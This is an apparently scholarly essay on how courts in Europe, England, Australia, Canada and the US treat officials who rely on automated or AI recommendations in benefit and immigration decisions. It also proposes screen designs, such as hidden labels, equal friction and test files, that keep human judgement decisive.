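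In German law, section 35a applies only if a court classifies the decision as fully automated. The court would do so if it regarded Carl's click as meaningless, and section 35a would then forbid the decision because the office had discretion. If the click counts, the decision is only partly automated and section 35a does not apply. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that partial and full automation are hard to separate. The claimant can also rely on the ordinary law of discretion, since German courts can annul a decision if the authority had discretion and did not use it.

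If Carl had opened every file, found the payslips inconclusive and left the default in place, a court using either technique would probably accept all 400 decisions. The Italian court would see an official who checked the output and found nothing to refute, and the German court would see a human exercise of discretion. Neither court would easily discover that the default had determined the outcome.

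The duty to give reasons could help, depending on how courts apply it. Ferrari Zumbini thinks an official who departs from a score should explain why, while one who agrees can cite the algorithm's criteria. The law would then make disagreeing with a score more work than agreeing with it, as the Home Office did in its immigration tool. Where the official has discretion, he should also have to explain why he chose suspension over the other lawful options, because a score cannot supply that reason.

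### What a court can annul and what a claimant must prove

An Italian court can annul an individual decision and examine the algorithm behind it. Under the April 2019 judgment, judges must review how the authority built the program, entered and managed the data, and chose the rule. They can then assess whether that rule is logical and reasonable. In a more cautious 2016 judgment, the Consiglio di Stato treated a complex formula for distributing arts funding as technical discretion, which courts review only to a limited extent. A claimant who challenges the choice of weights may therefore be less likely to succeed than one who shows that the program broke the statute.

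If a German authority fully automates a bound decision without a legal provision that permits it, the decision is unlawful but usually not void. Scholars regard this as a procedural mistake, and a court may disregard it under section 46 if it plainly made no difference to the outcome. A claimant whose savings really were over the limit would therefore gain nothing by challenging the decision. If the authority automates a decision that required discretion, the mistake is substantive, and the decision may even be void. The authority cannot repair a breach of section 35a afterwards, so it would have to start a new procedure.

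Different faults also require different evidence. The Italian teachers could see that lower-ranked colleagues had received better posts, so the result looked irrational before anyone had explained the program. Source code can show whether a program follows the law. Spain's Supreme Court made code easier to obtain in September 2025 by giving the non-profit Civio access to the code of BOSCO, which determines who qualifies for a social subsidy.

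The cleaner needs records of how Carl used the program, because the source code would not show whether he opened her file. The records would need to show what the program recommended, which documents he opened, how long he had them open and whether he changed anything. Italy's traceability duty should help, at least for AI systems, if courts take it to cover the official's actions as well as the program's.

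The cleaner can use Carl's 400 acceptances as evidence only if she can find out how often the program is wrong. If later appeals suggest that 5 percent of red labels are mistaken, and an officer who reads the files would notice half of those mistakes, he should reject about 10 labels in 400. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that he would reject none is less than one in 10,000. Carl's record would then give a court good reason to make the authority show what he did with the cleaner's file, though it would not prove that he ignored it.

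Even if the cleaner wins, the office can usually decide again, and Carl could press the same button. The teachers got a better remedy. In August 2017, while their appeal was pending, the Consiglio di Stato ordered the ministry to look for suitable local posts for them "beyond computer automatisms", and by the 2018/19 school year they were teaching at the level they had asked for. A similar order in the cleaner's case would send her payslips to another officer, who would decide before seeing the label.

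## What do common-law systems require of an official who relies on a machine?

Common-law courts mostly have no general statute on automation, so they apply the ordinary grounds of judicial review, in which a court checks whether an authority acted lawfully but does not decide the case afresh. Because these grounds concern how an official used their power, a court can find fault with a decision even though a human made it.

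Suppose the cleaner cannot pay her rent and applies to an English ministry for a hardship payment. By statute, the minister "may" make one to a person in severe need. The program that produced the red label finds the same mismatch in her earnings and recommends "refuse: earnings unreliable". She explained in her application that her employer often pays her in one month for work she did in another. An officer looks at the screen for two minutes and refuses the application in the minister's name.

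### Fettering of discretion

An authority fetters its discretion if it applies a fixed rule where the law requires it to consider each case. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, the Board of Trade had power to make grants for industrial equipment but refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant for them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with a great many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

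So the ministry may adopt a policy of refusing people whose earnings do not match, and may use a program to apply it. The cleaner's best argument is that she had something new to say. The officer listened if he read her explanation and decided that she should also have sent payslips. But he fettered the minister's discretion if he assumed that a mismatch always means refusal, or if the screen gave him no way to act on what she wrote.

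British Oxygen at least knew about the £25 rule and could argue against it. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but its officials followed a secret policy of detaining nearly all of them. The UK Supreme Court held this unlawful, partly because people need to know a policy before they can make representations about it. A threshold inside a program is much like that secret policy if staff routinely follow it and the ministry has not published it.

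In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) suggested that the rule against fettering may confine AI to assisting officials who exercise discretion, for example by raising "red flags" for them to examine. He thought using a system could be lawful if the official can show that he had the authority and competence to change the decision, that he considered all the relevant data, and that his oversight was more than a token gesture. The two-minute refusal would probably fail because the official did not consider all the data. But the red label on the cleaner's benefit file is also a red flag, so the safety of using AI in this way depends on how well the official then examines the file.

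Sales also pointed out that judges increasingly value policies that authorities apply consistently, with exceptions for unusual cases. *British Oxygen* gives authorities wide scope to use software that helps them apply policies this way.

### Who may take the decision

An authority may not hand its power to anyone the law has not authorised to use it. The main exception comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a company objected that an official rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory during the war. The Court of Appeal held that an official's decision counts as the minister's own, because ministers have too many functions to exercise them all in person, and that the minister answers for it to Parliament. The officer can therefore refuse the cleaner's application although the minister has never heard of her.

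According to Sales, one cannot assume that *Carltona* also covers a program, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person allows "delegation" to a machine. But he thought this might not be a significant issue where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid, which leaves the hard question of how active the human has to be.

*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is probably the closest English precedent. The housing minister had refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. If officers refuse every hardship payment that the program recommends against, they give the program the same veto. The evidence would differ, because the housing minister had set out his policy in the decision letter, whereas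 the cleaner's officer will write that he considered her application carefully.

Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule against delegation has become too weak and faces serious difficulties with algorithms. Judges developed the rule in response to the perceived needs of government in the 1940s. It is supposed to keep discretion with the person Parliament chose, and so keep that person politically accountable, but in practice it has allowed a great deal of delegation. *Carltona* supports his argument, because once a court treats the official's decision as the minister's, it has little reason to examine how the official reached it. Extending the same fiction to software would be harder to justify, because a minister can question an official about a decision, and an official who sees a policy going wrong can warn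 the minister.

Parliament can also remove the objection that a minister has delegated a decision to a machine. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may take many British benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation. A claimant under that Act could not raise that objection, but she could still complain that nobody had exercised a discretion or made proper inquiries.

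### What the official has to find out

The duty of inquiry comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to turn the schools into comprehensives. This meant it had to select pupils within a few months, while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

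The House of Lords ruled for the council in 1976. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it *unreasonable* to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without them.

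The officer in the cleaner's case seems to have made the same two errors. The statute required him to judge whether she was in severe need, but he considered only whether two sets of figures matched. He also failed to confirm an explanation that he could have checked with one telephone call to her employer.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty of reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. (Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, is a different author.) Samiul Huq thinks the amount of inquiry required should depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. In Britain this wider duty would fill a gap, because the special data protection safeguards do not apply when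 human involvement is meaningful.

Suitability matters because an overall accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose the program recommends 1,000 refusals, 100 of them for people with irregular hours, and is wrong in 40 of those 100 cases and 10 of the other 900. The ministry can truthfully tell its staff that 5 percent of the recommended refusals are wrong, but for people like the cleaner the figure is 40 percent. An officer who knew only the overall figure might sensibly follow the recommendation without asking for the cleaner's payslips, but would want to see them after learning the figure for people with irregular hours.

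An officer with twelve minutes per file cannot test software, so the duty makes sense only if the ministry does the testing and gives its staff the results in a usable form.

Judges may not enforce this strictly, because the standard is low. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case, a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq explains that the missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it, so showing that further inquiry would have been sensible is not enough.

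Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is sufficient. He argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Samiul Huq prefers to keep the existing standard. He thinks that an official's heavy reliance on a system can itself make information about the system's reliability central, so a court could require the official to inquire further without changing the standard.

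His solution is easier for a judge to adopt, but it helps mainly against an authority that has done almost nothing to test its program. An authority would be vulnerable to challenge if it had never checked how its program treats irregular earnings, but it would probably be safe if it had commissioned a mediocre evaluation, even if a better one would have exposed the problem. Craig's approach would catch the mediocre evaluation too, but it would draw judges into statistical arguments that they are not well placed to settle.

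English law already requires more where there is a risk of discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its statutory equality duty because it had never satisfied itself that its facial-recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. Neither the supplier's secrecy nor the fact that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it excused the force. Huq has this kind of inquiry into the software in mind, but in *Bridges* the duty to make it came from equality legislation, not *Tameside*.

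The cleaner might do better still with the ordinary duty of fairness. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Home Office had refused migrants settlement because they had declared different earnings to it and to the tax authority, which it took as a sign of dishonesty. The Court of Appeal held that it should first have told them what it suspected and let them respond. If the ministry suspects the cleaner of hiding earnings, she can rely on the same duty without proving anything about the program.

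### A letter that nobody decided to send

In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed it tax and interest. The letter gave a payout figure of about A$839,000, which it described as including the interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office then demanded more interest. An officer had produced the letter by typing details into a template for bulk letters, and the tax office said nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest.

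The Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office in 2018, by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so there was no decision to waive the interest, and Pintarich still owed it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to how authorities now make decisions, increasingly without human deliberation, and that an authority should not be able to disown a letter that any reasonable reader would take as its decision. His argument is stronger, at least where someone has relied on the letter. The majority's test lets an agency stand by a computer-generated letter when that suits it and otherwise disown it on the ground that no one deliberated.

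The requirement of a mental process could work against the people it appears to protect, such as the cleaner. If Carl confirmed her suspension without any thought, she might argue that nobody had decided to suspend her and that the payments were still due. The agency could answer that a court would then have no decision to review under the usual statute, and she would have to look for another way to bring her case. Australian legislation often avoids the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of a named official.

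### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's system of penalties for job seekers shows how a statute can grant a discretion that does not exist in practice. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people receiving unemployment benefits must attend appointments and look for work. Those who repeatedly fail to do so lose one week's payment, then two weeks' payment, and then have their payment cancelled. After that, they must wait four weeks and reapply.

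Before April 2022, the authority had a bound power at the last stage. If a job seeker had persistently failed to meet her obligations and had no reasonable excuse, the authority "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The government explained that the authority could now decide not to impose a penalty that would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

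The software stayed as it was. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that an official at the benefits agency considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If he thought not, he recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment at once. Nobody considered whether cancellation was the right response. By July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments this way. Another 45 lost theirs automatically after the pause, under a different section of the Act.

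The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations contrary to law. The department had the power to use computer programs for decisions, but permission to automate a decision does not remove the discretion that the decision requires. The Ombudsman is not a court, and he acknowledges in his guide to automation that Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, but in this case neither a person nor a program had exercised it.

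Unlike Carl, who was careless, these officials may well have weighed each excuse conscientiously, and the whole process could have passed a test of "meaningful human involvement". But they decided only one of the two questions the law now contained. Anyone checking for human judgement therefore has to look at each choice in the statute separately.

The mistake began in the drafting, when the department's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Both agencies told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that they had left the software and procedures unchanged because they saw the amendment as describing what they already did.

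The system has since returned only in part. On 26 October 2026, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations restarted suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for not reconnecting with the service within four weeks. Cancellations for persistent failures are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), the head of the department expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once safeguards for human decision-making are in place. Under the plan in the department's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, officials will first have to consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness.

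General reform has been slower. The Robodebt scheme unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income over fortnights, much as Michigan averaged quarterly wages. In 2023, a royal commission into the scheme called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government consulted on one and received over 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026, the Australian Government again promised, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, to develop a framework for federal agencies.

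Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has meanwhile introduced her own bill, on which parliament began work on 7 September 2026 and which has not become law. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents the bill as Australia's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a parliamentary tracking site, it would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements and would require a human override for high-risk uses. For now, Senate committees are the main check on new legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal bills, warns departments that these committees look for automation that could fetter a discretionary power.

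### Canada: the reasons, whatever produced them

Canadian judges have focused more on the decision than on the software. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian man applied for a work permit to start a lift and escalator business. A visa officer refused the application because he was not satisfied that the man would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant blamed Chinook, a tool that shows officers applications in a spreadsheet and helps them prepare refusal notes.

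The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that the officer had made the decision. It held that a court should uphold a reasonable decision and set aside an unreasonable one whether or not anyone had used artificial intelligence. Doing otherwise, it said, would "elevate process over substance". (The immigration department denies that Chinook uses AI.) Later judgments have mostly followed this approach. Using Chinook is not unfair in itself, and an applicant who complains about it needs evidence of what it did in her own case.

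One great advantage of this is that applicants can win without knowing anything about the software. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, Canadian courts have expected an official's reasons to address the applicant's central arguments, and the Federal Court regularly sets aside visa refusals that consist of stock phrases. The cleaner would have a good case in Canada if her refusal ignored her explanation about the months in which her employer paid her.

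The approach works only if bad decisions come with bad reasons. A court can easily recognise stock phrases, but if it looked only at the reasons, it would uphold a polite rejection of the cleaner's explanation, even if software had drafted it for an officer who never read her application. Process and substance are also harder to separate than the court suggested in *Haghshenas* when the statute gives a person a choice, because the applicant is entitled to have a person make that choice.

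### The United States: reasons and rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American courts set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The standard account of this test comes from *State Farm* (1983), a case in which regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The agency must also defend its decision on the reasons it gave at the time.

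An official who wrote only "risk score: 80" would have difficulty meeting this test, because the number does not explain why he refused. He would be more likely to meet it if his template supplied a paragraph of explanation, whether or not that paragraph described his thinking.

Talbert argues that the agency behind eCAT, the template that American disability examiners must use, made a rule in private when it removed a lawful option from the software. Under the same Act, an agency must normally publish a binding rule in draft and take public comments before adopting it. Statements of policy are exempt, but courts have found that a document may be a rule, whatever the agency calls it, if the agency treats it as binding on its staff. Software that removes a lawful option binds staff more tightly than a memo, which an examiner can ignore.

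The argument is strong for the detention tool that stopped recommending release and weaker for eCAT. The Act exempts rules of internal procedure, and the social security agency can argue that a blocked field only stops its examiners from misusing a regulation that remains in force. A judge who hears the claimant's appeal applies that regulation, not the template. The Act also exempts benefit programmes, but that would not help the agency because Congress has separately required public comment on the agency's regulations. The answer probably depends on whether examiners can get round the block in practice.

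In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget also told agencies to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights. Agencies had to test their systems, train the staff who used them and provide human oversight. They had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human.

The Trump administration replaced these instructions in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to apply its practices. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This definition applies even when an official signs the decision, which makes it wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. The memorandum keeps testing, training, human oversight and a route of appeal, but drops the opt-out and the separate duty to notify people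 who have been harmed. Without notice, the route of appeal is less useful. Both documents are instructions from the White House to agencies, so claimants cannot ordinarily sue to enforce them.

### Proving that nobody thought

In all four countries, the claimant has to show what went wrong in a decision-making process she did not see. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights notes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

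American law requires an official who decides a case to consider the evidence himself, but makes it hard to check whether he did. Both points were settled in a long dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the agriculture secretary had to consider the evidence himself. When the case returned in 1941, the Court held that the lower court should not have let lawyers question him about how he had done so. Courts presume that officials do their duty, and they seldom allow such questioning without strong evidence of bad faith.

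English procedure creates similar obstacles in other ways. Judicial review relies mostly on written statements, and disclosure of documents is not automatic. But the authority owes the court a duty of candour, so it must explain the relevant facts even when they hurt its case. Sales proposed that this duty should apply before the claim begins when someone challenges an automated system, because the claimant needs the information to get permission to sue. He also suggested that judges be more willing to extend the three-month time limit, and that the authority should have to explain how its system works when there are signs of a systemic fault. These changes would be valuable, and none of them needs legislation.

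Successful challenges have usually relied on evidence of a general practice, so it did not matter what an individual official had been thinking. The housing minister in *Lavender* had stated his policy in the letter. In *Lumba*, documents exposed the Home Office's secret practice. The fault in the Australian system was visible in its sequence of steps, none of which allowed anyone to exercise the discretion.

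Statistics can also show that officials are probably not making individual decisions. In *Velesaca v Decker* (2020), detainees sued the New York office of the American immigration agency. Before June 2017, the office had released about 47 percent of the people whom the agency itself considered low-risk; afterwards, it released about 3 percent. Without requiring proof that a particular officer had ignored a particular file, a federal judge found that the office had probably adopted an unlawful policy of refusing release. The judge ordered it to resume making individual decisions while the case continued.

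An English court might be more reluctant. Sales pointed to a 2021 judgment in which the UK Supreme Court declined to treat an unacceptable risk of unfairness as enough reason to strike down a policy, partly because judges are not well equipped to assess the statistics. That judgment concerned the lawfulness of a written policy, so it should not stop a claimant from using acceptance rates as evidence of how officials actually behave.

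| | What the claimant usually has to show | What she usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| England | A fixed rule, a decision taken by someone else, or irrationally poor inquiry | A new decision |
| Australia | A legal error, and normally a "decision" to challenge | A new decision |
| Canada | Unreasonable reasons or an unfair procedure | A new decision by another officer |
| United States (federal) | An unexplained choice, or a binding rule made without public comment | A new decision, or an order against the practice |

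A claimant who wins may therefore gain little. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would highly likely have been substantially the same had the official acted lawfully. A ministry could argue that the cleaner's figures did not match and that any officer would have refused her. The prisoners in *Lumba* proved that the Home Office had detained them unlawfully, but they received only £1 each because it could have detained them lawfully under its published policy.

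A software fault can also affect thousands of earlier decisions. Sales thought courts might have to devise orders that do justice to the claimant without forcing the authority to scrap an expensive and generally effective system. Since 2022, English judges have been able to delay the effect of an order that quashes a decision, which gives the authority time to make repairs but leaves people waiting. In Australia, people who lost their payments can claim compensation from the employment department, which began sending invitations in October 2026, more than two years after it stopped the cancellations.

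An appeal on the merits, where the law provides one, removes most of these problems. A British benefits tribunal decides the claim again on the evidence, so the cleaner can bring her payslips and need not prove anything about the program or the officer. This helps her more than most doctrines of judicial review could. But an appeal helps only those who bring one, and many of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud never appealed.

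## Which working arrangements keep the official's judgement decisive?

By the time a court hears the cleaner's case, her payments have stopped. The EU's AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the software and the conditions in which officials use it. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) explains that these include systems that affect access to essential public services. The program that produces the red label would probably be high-risk, unless it only compares figures by fixed rules and so does not count as AI.

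### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 mainly addresses providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system.

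Article 14(4)(b) mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. A warning on the login page might be enough, but an officer who has read it still has twelve minutes per file and a box to fill in if he disagrees. Article 14 does not mention defaults or extra steps required only for disagreement. A regulator who objected to them would have to rely on the general duty in Article 14(1), which covers the interface and requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

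The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers public benefits, helps to make decisions about them. The cleaner would therefore learn about the program even though an officer signed her letter. Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

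Article 26 does not mention time, although "support" could include it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations tend to cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart can show who has authority, but not whether they have time to use it.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera with a watchlist: nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer misses a fifth of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. But two people comparing the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake, and a reviewer who can see a colleague's approval may add little. The rule also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which a false match can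 do the most harm. The second check is not required there if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The resulting amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

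| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The 2030 date was already in the original Act. A benefits office that installs its program before December 2027 could therefore run it unchanged until August 2030 without meeting these requirements. The amendment also softened the duty to train staff, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which would be a good place to address defaults, friction and time.

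### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An agency could hide the red label until the officer has read the payslips and recorded his own view. The label then cannot influence his first reading, and the record shows whether he changed his mind after seeing it.

The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 199 laypeople in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to identify and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

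| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Delayed suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the AI's suggestion raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the questions the AI got wrong, though participants still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so this gain alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and this suggests that participants also rejected more good advice. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports a pause before the advice, but not a recorded judgement in particular.

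*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) reports two later experiments on legal judgements. People who judged before seeing incorrect AI support were more accurate than people who saw it first. In the larger experiment, seeing correct support first did not significantly improve accuracy. These comparisons use the judgements people made before seeing any AI support, so they do not show how well people stick to a sound judgement after seeing it.

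That second step can go wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants decided first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at someone's own answer is especially persuasive. After the officer has recorded his view, the screen should therefore show him which weeks triggered the label without rebutting his answer.

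Deciding first could also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that a participant adopted the AI's answer were 42 percent lower, after adjustment for whether the person and the AI were right. An officer who feels sure that a claimant is honest may ignore good evidence that the claimant is not.

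None of these studies took place in a working public office. They give an agency a reason to try the arrangement, but they do not show how much it would improve benefits decisions.

### Friction, defaults and alternatives

Equal friction means that accepting a recommendation takes as much work as rejecting it. In the earlier model, this removes the extra effort that raises an official's threshold for overriding. An agency can achieve it by dropping the explanation box for rejections or by adding one for acceptances. Dropping the box takes less work but leaves no reasons on file. No study seems to have tested equal friction directly in a public office, so the case for it rests on the model and on evidence that paperwork changed police stops.

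Leaving the outcome field blank makes the officer choose an outcome, which takes one click. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results were the same. If officers feel the same way, leaving a preselected "suspend payment" in place may trouble them less than selecting it themselves. The agency must still decide what happens if nobody acts, and for a suspension the safer default is to continue payments.

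A screen could also set out several lawful options with their likely consequences. This should help an officer who has forgotten that he may keep paying while he asks for payslips. But the 2024 study of contrasting explanations found that showing a second option did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was usually a poor choice too, so participants picked the better of two bad answers. Listing options is therefore useful only if the list includes the right one, so the agency should take the list from the statute and not let the program select it.

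Written explanations cannot reliably replace these changes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on tutoring decisions. AI-written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), AI-written analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. Highlighting the weeks where the cleaner's figures disagree therefore seems safer than providing a fluent paragraph about why she looks suspicious.

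### Test files and files without advice

A seeded test case is an old file with a known outcome, to which the agency has added a deliberately wrong recommendation. The officer handles it like any other file, but the decision has no effect on anyone. These cases remind officers that the program makes mistakes and show the agency how many of the planted errors officers catch.

The closest evidence comes from other professions. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Test files with deliberately wrong recommendations would let officers see mistakes more often, but the review does not show that this would work in a benefits office. Test files also take up working time, and too many wrong recommendations could teach staff to distrust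 a good program, so the agency should include some test files with correct recommendations.

An agency can also withhold the recommendation in a random sample of real files. Comparing these with the other files shows how much the recommendation changes decisions. The officer also gets practice deciding without it. If he does not know in advance which files are in the sample, he has a reason to take his first judgement seriously, because it may be final. However, claimants in the sample lose whatever benefit the program brings. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient in 42 percent of questions, against 56 percent for people given an immediate suggestion.

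### Time, blame and reasons

None of this helps an officer who has no time to read the file. Protected time means the agency sets its workload target only after measuring how long a proper review takes. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is weak evidence for this arrangement, because the participants had only one picture to study. The reduction in caseload is easier to estimate. If a file takes 20 minutes instead of 12, an officer can handle 24 in an eight-hour day instead of 40.

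Officers also need protection from being blamed more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly accepting its output. This imbalance can deter them from overriding even when it takes no extra work. An agency could promise not to penalise an override that rests on a fact in the file, and review wrong acceptances as seriously as wrong overrides. The evidence here is indirect and comes mostly from courts and immigration offices. The promise should not protect an officer who overrides without opening the file.

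If Carl had to give reasons when he agreed with the system as well as when he departed from it, he would have to write something about each claimant. Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone can approve an output without understanding anything about it, and proposes that every important choice come with a statement of what would have changed it. An officer who suspends the cleaner's payments might write, "I would have kept paying if her employer had confirmed the late wages." Anyone reading this can check whether the officer rang the employer.

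Lumbroso writes about people who delegate work to AI agents, and he supports the proposal with illustrations rather than a controlled test. Prompting people to reflect is not enough by itself. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants were encouraged by reflective questions to think more critically, but still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

### A benefit-suspension screen, before and after

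A benefits office could combine these arrangements as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Only files with a red label | Flagged files mixed with unflagged and test files |
| First view | "High risk: suspend payment" | Declared earnings, employer's reports and the claimant's explanation |
| First judgement | None | An outcome and how sure the officer is |
| Recommendation | Visible immediately | Visible after the first judgement, but never in one flagged file in twenty |
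| Options | "Confirm" or "reject" | Suspend, keep paying and ask for payslips, or take no action |
| Reasons | Only for rejecting | For every outcome: the deciding fact, and what would have changed the decision |
| Time | 12 minutes | 20 minutes, or longer if the officer needs to make inquiries |

Hiding the label achieves little unless the queue mixes flagged and unflagged files. An officer who knows that the program flagged all his files already knows what it recommends.

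In the new version, the officer opens the cleaner's file and sees her weekly earnings beside the employer's quarterly figures. He reads her note about late wages, selects "keep paying and ask for payslips" and records that he is fairly sure. The screen then shows that the program flagged two weeks in March and, in plain grey text, that 30 of the last 100 similar mismatches were undeclared earnings. He rings the employer, who confirms that the March payment was for work in February, and he closes the file without asking for payslips.

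If a fifth of the 24 files he handles each day are unflagged or test files, he gets through about 19 flagged files instead of 40, less than half as many. The office would have to hire more staff, accept a backlog or raise the score at which the program flags a claimant. Raising the score may be the best choice if many of the current flags are weak, though the office would then miss some people who had concealed earnings.

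### Records that show whether anyone judged

The system generates the logs that the AI Act requires, and they need not show what the officer read. Six months is also a short time to keep them, given that in 2017 Michigan was still reviewing fraud findings from 2013. An agency should keep the record of a decision at least until the deadlines for appeals and court challenges have passed.

| Record | What it helps to detect | What it cannot prove |
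|---|---|---|
| Documents opened and time on file | Decisions made without reading the evidence | That the officer thought about what he opened |
| First judgement, recommendation and final decision | How often the program changed his mind | That the change was an improvement |
| Overrides, separately for "suspend" and "continue" | Officers who reject only lenient advice | That either rate is right |
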